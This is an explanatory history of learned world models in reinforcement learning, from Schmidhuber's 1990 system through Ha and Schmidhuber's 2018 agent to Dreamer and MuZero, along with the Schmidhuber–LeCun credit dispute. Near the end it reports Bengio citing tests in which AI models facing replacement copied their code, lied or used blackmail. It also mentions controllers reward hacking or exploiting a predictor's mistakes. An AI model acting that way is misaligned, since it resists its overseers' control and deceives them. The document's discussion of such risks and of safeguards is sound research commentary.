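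Agents without a predictive model have also matched the 2018 scores in both games. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha evolved such an agent with 3,667 weights. It selects the ten most important patches of each frame and passes only their positions to a small LSTM. The agent scored 914 ± 15 in the racing game and 1,125 ± 589 in *Doom*. Chang and Futagami's random networks also passed *Doom*, with 922 ± 450.

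All these agents practised in the real game, though. Tang, Nguyen and Ha's *Doom* agent played 1,280 games in every generation, so eight generations used more games than Ha and Schmidhuber recorded to train V and M. In the dream, C can practise any number of times without playing another real game.

Training V and M separately also made learning easier. Risi and Stanley (2020), in *Deep Innovation Protection*, tried to evolve all three parts together on *Doom*, but the plain method that had worked for racing failed. A change to V or M usually disrupts a C that has adapted to the old version, so evolution discards the change before C can readjust. Risi and Stanley had to protect agents with recently changed parts from competition to reach a score of 824 ± 492. Learning to predict may not be necessary for this game, but it let V and M learn something useful before C had any skill.

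### What the paper took from the earlier work

Ha and Schmidhuber took the recurrent model M, which predicts the next input one step at a time, from the 1990 system, along with the idea of feeding its predictions back in place of real inputs. They took the controller C from the 2015 proposal, in which it reads M's internal activity, learns by evolution and leaves M's weights fixed. The bell-curve mixtures and the variational autoencoder came from more recent work by others.

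The 2018 agent also leaves a lot out. C doesn't learn from a gradient through the model, although *World Models* points out that this would be possible in the dream because M is differentiable. C sends M only its actions and can't send learned queries. Neither experiment uses a curiosity reward, since the recordings come from random play. The agent also doesn't look ahead before it acts. It uses the dream only for training, and in the real game C reacts at once to the current code and M's activity.

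"World Models" calls simulating the future step by step "rather naive" compared with the 2015 proposal, and leaves experiments with the more general designs for later. Its results therefore support training a small controller with the help of a large learned model, but they don't test the boldest part of the 2015 paper.

V's output also confirmed a weakness of learning by compression alone. V reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in *Doom*, which doesn't matter for the task, but failed to reproduce the tiles on the racing track, which earn the points. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training V together with an M that predicts reward, so that V learns what matters for the task, though V might then need retraining for each new task.

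### Training in rounds for harder tasks

Random play was enough to train M because both games are simple. In a game with locked doors, for example, an agent that acts at random might never see what is behind them, and M could not simulate it. For such tasks, *World Models* proposes repeating a cycle, adapted from the 2015 paper:

1. Start with random weights for M and C.
2. Let the agent act in the real environment and store everything it does and observes.
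3. Train M on the stored data, then train C in the dream.
4. If the agent can't yet do the task, return to step 2 with the improved C.

M would now have to predict rewards and the agent's own actions as well as its observations. By predicting the actions, M would gradually absorb skills that C had already learned, such as walking. C could then stay small and mainly choose where to walk.

The cycle works only if C goes to places that M doesn't yet know. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding C when M's training error in the real environment is high, as in the 1990 curiosity reward. They also mention rewarding improvement in compression, as in the 2015 proposal. M might also lack room for everything the agent records, and might forget old situations as it learns new ones, as the 1990 networks did. The paper tests none of these ideas, because a single round was enough for both games.

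## What later planning agents share with the design, and who gets the credit

Other researchers soon made training cycles like the one proposed in *World Models* work on much harder tasks, though they used the model in different ways.

| Agent | What the model predicts | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| C and M, 1990 | Next input, including pain | The gradient through M changes C's weights |
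| *World Models*, 2018 | Next latent code, chance of dying | C evolves in the dream |
| PlaNet, 2018 | Latent codes, reward | Searches over action sequences before each move |
| MuZero, 2019 | Reward, future reward, promising moves | Searches a tree of moves before each move |
| Dreamer, 2020 | Latent codes, reward | The gradient through the model trains a controller |
| DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | Latent codes, reward | Reinforcement learning in the dream trains a controller |

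### Searching with the model, or learning from it

PlaNet, by Danijar Hafner, Ha and colleagues, has a learned model but no trained controller. Before each move, it draws many random sequences of actions and runs each through the model. It then draws new sequences similar to those with the highest predicted reward. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again. The 2018 agent uses a similar search method, CMA-ES, but to find C's weights during training rather than actions at every step.

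MuZero, from DeepMind, explores a branching tree of possible moves. According to DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, a history of world models, it reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Its model predicts the reward for each move, the total reward likely to follow, and which moves are worth exploring, but it never predicts an image. Unlike V in 2018, it therefore doesn't have to encode irrelevant visual details. But such a model has little to learn from when rewards are rare.

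Dreamer returns to a trained controller, called the actor. It also merges V and M into one jointly trained model that predicts reward, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that each dream starts from a situation the agent has really encountered. The dream can be short because a critic estimates the reward to come after it ends.

For each imagined moment t, Dreamer calculates a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

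V_t^λ = r̂_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(z_{t+1}) + λV_{t+1}^λ]

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward, V(z_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next latent code, and V_{t+1}^λ is the same target one step later in the dream. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets the weight of the later target relative to the critic's estimate. Suppose the predicted reward is 0, the critic's estimate is 2, and the later target is 4. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the target is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.9. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them.

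The first Dreamer trained its actor by passing gradients back through its model. Schmidhuber's 1990 system did this too, and one version also had a critic. In this respect Dreamer is closer to the 1990 system than the 2018 agent is. But the 1990 system measured its error in the real environment and took only the derivative from M, while Dreamer gets both the error and the derivative from its model. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 instead try out actions in the dream and make the successful ones more likely, which doesn't require the model's derivatives.

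All these agents still simulate the future step by step, an approach Schmidhuber criticised in 2015. None has a controller that learns to query its model. According to Sakana AI, Schmidhuber granted at the Tokyo event in October 2026 that such planning is good enough for chess and Go.

### Results in Minecraft and on robots

Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The algorithm's best-known result is collecting diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Each game has a new random world, and the player must make a series of tools before collecting diamonds. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human data or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained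 found diamonds within 100 million steps, while none of the competing methods they tested found any.

The DreamerV3 experiments also give better evidence for learning to predict than the 2018 racing game did. The researchers stopped either the reward signals or the input-reconstruction signals from shaping the model's latent codes. DreamerV3 depended mostly on the reconstruction signals, which are not specific to any task.

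Dreamer 4 comes closer to the *Doom* experiment, because its controller trains entirely in the dream. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recordings, without practising in the game. It did far better than OpenAI's VPT agent with 100 times less data, and it also beat agents that only imitated the recorded actions, so practising in the dream helped. The model has two billion parameters, about 400 times as many as V and M had in 2018. Its recordings show people playing, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's came from random play. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't show that an agent can discover how to find diamonds without first seeing competent play.

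Later models don't have to be recurrent either. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new memory method on three descendants of Dreamer. DreamerV3 uses an ordinary recurrent network, the second uses a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models), and the third uses a structured state-space model, another way of handling long sequences. The important feature of the 1990 design was a memory of past inputs, and there are now several ways to provide one.

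Researchers are also using dreams to stop robots from forgetting, a problem Schmidhuber's networks had in 1990. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a robot learns new tasks in a world model and uses the same model to rehearse old ones. One of the models tested often fails to generate a whole successful attempt at an unfamiliar task, but its shorter transitions are still plausible enough for rehearsal.

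*World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes from a February meeting at the Montreal institute Mila, describes a direct test of transfer to a real robot. Shuran Song presented World Gymnast, which trains a robot's controller inside a model that generates video. When an outside group ran the robot, controllers trained in the learned model beat those trained in a conventional software simulator on three of four tasks, and updating the model with real data improved performance further. These results strongly support the training cycle proposed in 2018. Song also described reward hacking, a problem closely related to model exploitation. When her team gave separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object, the controller got stuck at picking up.

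### Which connections are documented

The best-documented connection to later planning agents is Ha. He said in Tokyo that he learned to divide an agent into C and M from Schmidhuber's papers of 1990 to 2015, and *World Models* describes itself as a distillation of their key concepts. Ha then co-wrote PlaNet with Hafner, who later developed Dreamer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2018 division into vision, memory and controller as a pattern that later methods "inherit and modify".

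Later agents did not necessarily inherit every feature they share with the 1990 design. Dreamer's use of gradients through the model also resembles earlier work by Werbos, Jordan, and Nguyen and Widrow. MuZero extends DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used tree search with the rules of each game built in. MuZero's learned model makes it more like C and M than AlphaZero was, but that resemblance isn't evidence of where the idea came from.

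DeSegur instead divides the work into two lines. He places Schmidhuber's 1990 work in the first, planning by simulation. He credits Nguyen and Widrow with the second, training a controller through a model, and places Dreamer there. This misclassifies the 1990 work, because the gradient through the model M was central to Schmidhuber's algorithm, as the title "Making the world differentiable" indicates. The distinction does fit the 2018 agent, whose controller C learned by evolution.

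Thrun, Möller and Linden also combined planning and gradients in 1990. In their paper *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, a network proposes a plan based on experience. The program then links copies of the world model in a chain, one for each step, and uses gradient descent to improve the plan before the agent carries it out. Schmidhuber used the gradient to change C's weights, while they used it to change the planned actions themselves. They applied the method to a robot task and to pole balancing. Their method is the closest 1990 counterpart to PlaNet, although PlaNet improves its plans by random search.

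### What "world model" now means

The argument over credit is harder to follow because the term has spread to very different systems. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by what they produce:

- Renderers produce images for people to look at. An example is Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. The buildings may look right without having any consistent three-dimensional structure.
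- Simulators produce the state of a world, such as the positions and movements of objects, accurately enough for people or programs to work with.
- Planners produce actions. Given an observation and a goal, they determine what an agent should do next.

C and M together form a planner. M alone is best described as a rough simulator, because C can practise in it but it doesn't explicitly calculate positions or forces. C doesn't need pictures to practise, so success at generating realistic video is weak evidence that Schmidhuber's design works, unless an agent can use the video to choose better actions.

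World Labs traces the phrase "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Schmidhuber makes the narrower claim, according to DeSegur, that his February 1990 report was the first to call a predictive neural network a "world model". Thrun, Möller and Linden used the term in the title of their paper later that year, so it spread quickly or was already in use. Schmidhuber may well have been the first to apply it to a neural network, but that wouldn't show who invented the method.

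### The dispute with Yann LeCun

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted a position paper proposing machines that plan with learned world models. Schmidhuber objected that it "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015". He was right about the omission, since LeCun (2022) cites both versions of Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper but none of Schmidhuber's earlier work. LeCun also did not cite Nguyen and Widrow, whom he has since named as predecessors.

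LeCun replied on OpenReview, a site for public comments on papers, that neither he nor Schmidhuber had invented the idea. As DeSegur quotes him, he traced differentiable models to optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers had also long fitted models to measurements, a practice called system identification. For neural networks that learn such models, he listed Jordan, Widrow, Robinson and Fallside, Narendra, and Werbos, "all predating your own work".

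Schmidhuber had credited most of these people himself in 1990, so the two sides agree on much of the history. They disagree about how much he added and how much credit an early version of an idea deserves. ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a 2022 interview, includes replies from Schmidhuber that the site added. LeCun said it was "very easy to do flag-planting", meaning to publish an idea without experiments or theory. He listed the steps that follow an idea as a toy problem, a real problem, a theory and a product, and said that Schmidhuber wanted all the credit for the first step, the idea. Schmidhuber denied this, and said that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it.

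LeCun also said he claimed no priority for most of the paper. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had elsewhere listed his "main original contributions" and that most of these were already in the older papers.

The argument resumed in April 2026, after LeCun gave a lecture at Brown University. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said large language models are not the future of AI. After a complaint that he had not credited Schmidhuber in the lecture, LeCun wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by DeSegur, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He also wrote, "Ideas are a dime a dozen," and again pointed to optimal control and to Nguyen and Widrow.

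LeCun is right that training a controller through a model came before Schmidhuber's version. But his description of flag-planting doesn't fit the 1990 work, which included an algorithm and experiments, though only on toy problems, and is much better suited to the untested proposals in "On Learning to Think". His point about making ideas work helps explain why researchers cite the 2018 paper more readily than its predecessors. It doesn't excuse leaving the predecessors out, because citing an early paper takes little effort and doesn't take credit away from the people who later made the idea practical. LeCun told Analytics India Magazine in 2022 that there is "a whole chain of contributions", and the early papers are part of that chain.

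In a related quarrel, Schmidhuber says that LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a learned summary of its data instead of the data itself, is essentially a method he and Daniel Prelinger published in 1992. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces LeCun's reply, a joke that he had invented everything in high school by writing f(x) = 0.

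### Schmidhuber's plans in 2026

Schmidhuber has had several prominent opportunities to make his case this year. At the Mila meeting in February, he argued that all the conceptual pieces for a general AI based on world models existed before 2000, and that researchers now need to combine and scale them. He gave a keynote at another workshop on world models on April 27, according to *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), a programme page from the machine-learning conference ICLR.

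He became Sakana AI's chief scientific advisor on September 24 while keeping his other positions, the company announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026). The company wants to build world models that simulate the physical consequences of an action before a machine takes it, for use in manufacturing and robotics. In October, Ha said that this plan differs little from C and M, which shows that the design still guides research, though the plan has not yet produced results. The company expects to release its first small language model in spring 2027 if all goes well.

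In 2014 Schmidhuber co-founded a company to build AI for the physical world around neural world models. He now writes that it may have been "a bit ahead of time", because real robots are so challenging. That experience supports LeCun's point about how much work remains after someone has the idea.

### Curious agents or predictors without goals

Schmidhuber wants agents that use their models to pursue rewards and that look for new things to learn. His argument is about learning rather than safety. He says an agent in the physical world can't download everything it needs to know. In his retrospective he compares the curious 1990 system to a physicist or a baby, because it invents experiments to collect "limited but relevant data". Although he said at Mila that M could also learn from online videos, he still considers the controller's chosen actions an essential source of knowledge.

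Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, wants to separate prediction from action. According to the Mila notes, he fears that training on human data and human approval gives AI systems hidden goals, such as self-preservation. He cited tests in which models facing replacement tried to copy their code, lied or used blackmail. His alternative, "Scientist AI", would estimate the probabilities of different explanations of the data without preferring any outcome, much as the laws of physics predict an event whether or not it harms anyone.

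To test whether such a predictor is pursuing a goal, Bengio compares two probabilities:

G(Q) = P(goal achieved | Q is deployed) − P(goal achieved | no prediction)

If a goal has a 10% chance without any prediction and a 60% chance once people use the predictor Q, the score is 0.5. Bengio counts Q as an agent if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. He argues that a high score is very unlikely to arise by accident, because achieving a goal usually takes many coordinated actions. If each of 100 moves had a one in 100 chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 10^200.

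Training is not random, however, and could favour goal-seeking habits even if chance alone would never produce them. When an audience member raised a version of this objection, Bengio answered that the training rules are meant to prevent such habits. The predictor learns only from past data, its score never depends on the consequences of its predictions, and no gradient passes through the world model. These rules exclude both the 1990 method, which trained C with that gradient, and training in the dream. M alone is closer to what Bengio wants, because it learns only to predict what it has recorded. In Schmidhuber's design, though, C's search for reward and novelty determines what M records.

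The main disagreement is therefore about whether a predictor can learn enough without a curious agent to gather its data. Some evidence from robotics supports Schmidhuber. Song said video often doesn't capture friction, force and sliding, and that data from the robot's own actions helped correct her model. But such data could also come from experiments that people choose, which would preserve some of the separation that Bengio wants.

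LeCun, who spoke at the same meeting, would keep the agent but build fixed limits into its planning, so that it rejects any plan that its model predicts will break them. He called this "safe by construction", but the agent will still accept a harmful plan if its model wrongly predicts that the plan is harmless.

Bengio's proposal faces a similar difficulty when people want the system to act. He expects people to build agents on top of the predictor, with humans in control of the goals. The controller in such an agent would again rely on a model, and if it were trained to get high scores, it could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Bengio answers that the predictor should express high confidence only when it is right, so an agent could refuse any action the predictor does not confidently judge safe. That would help only if the predictor stays reliable in the unfamiliar situations the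 agent creates.
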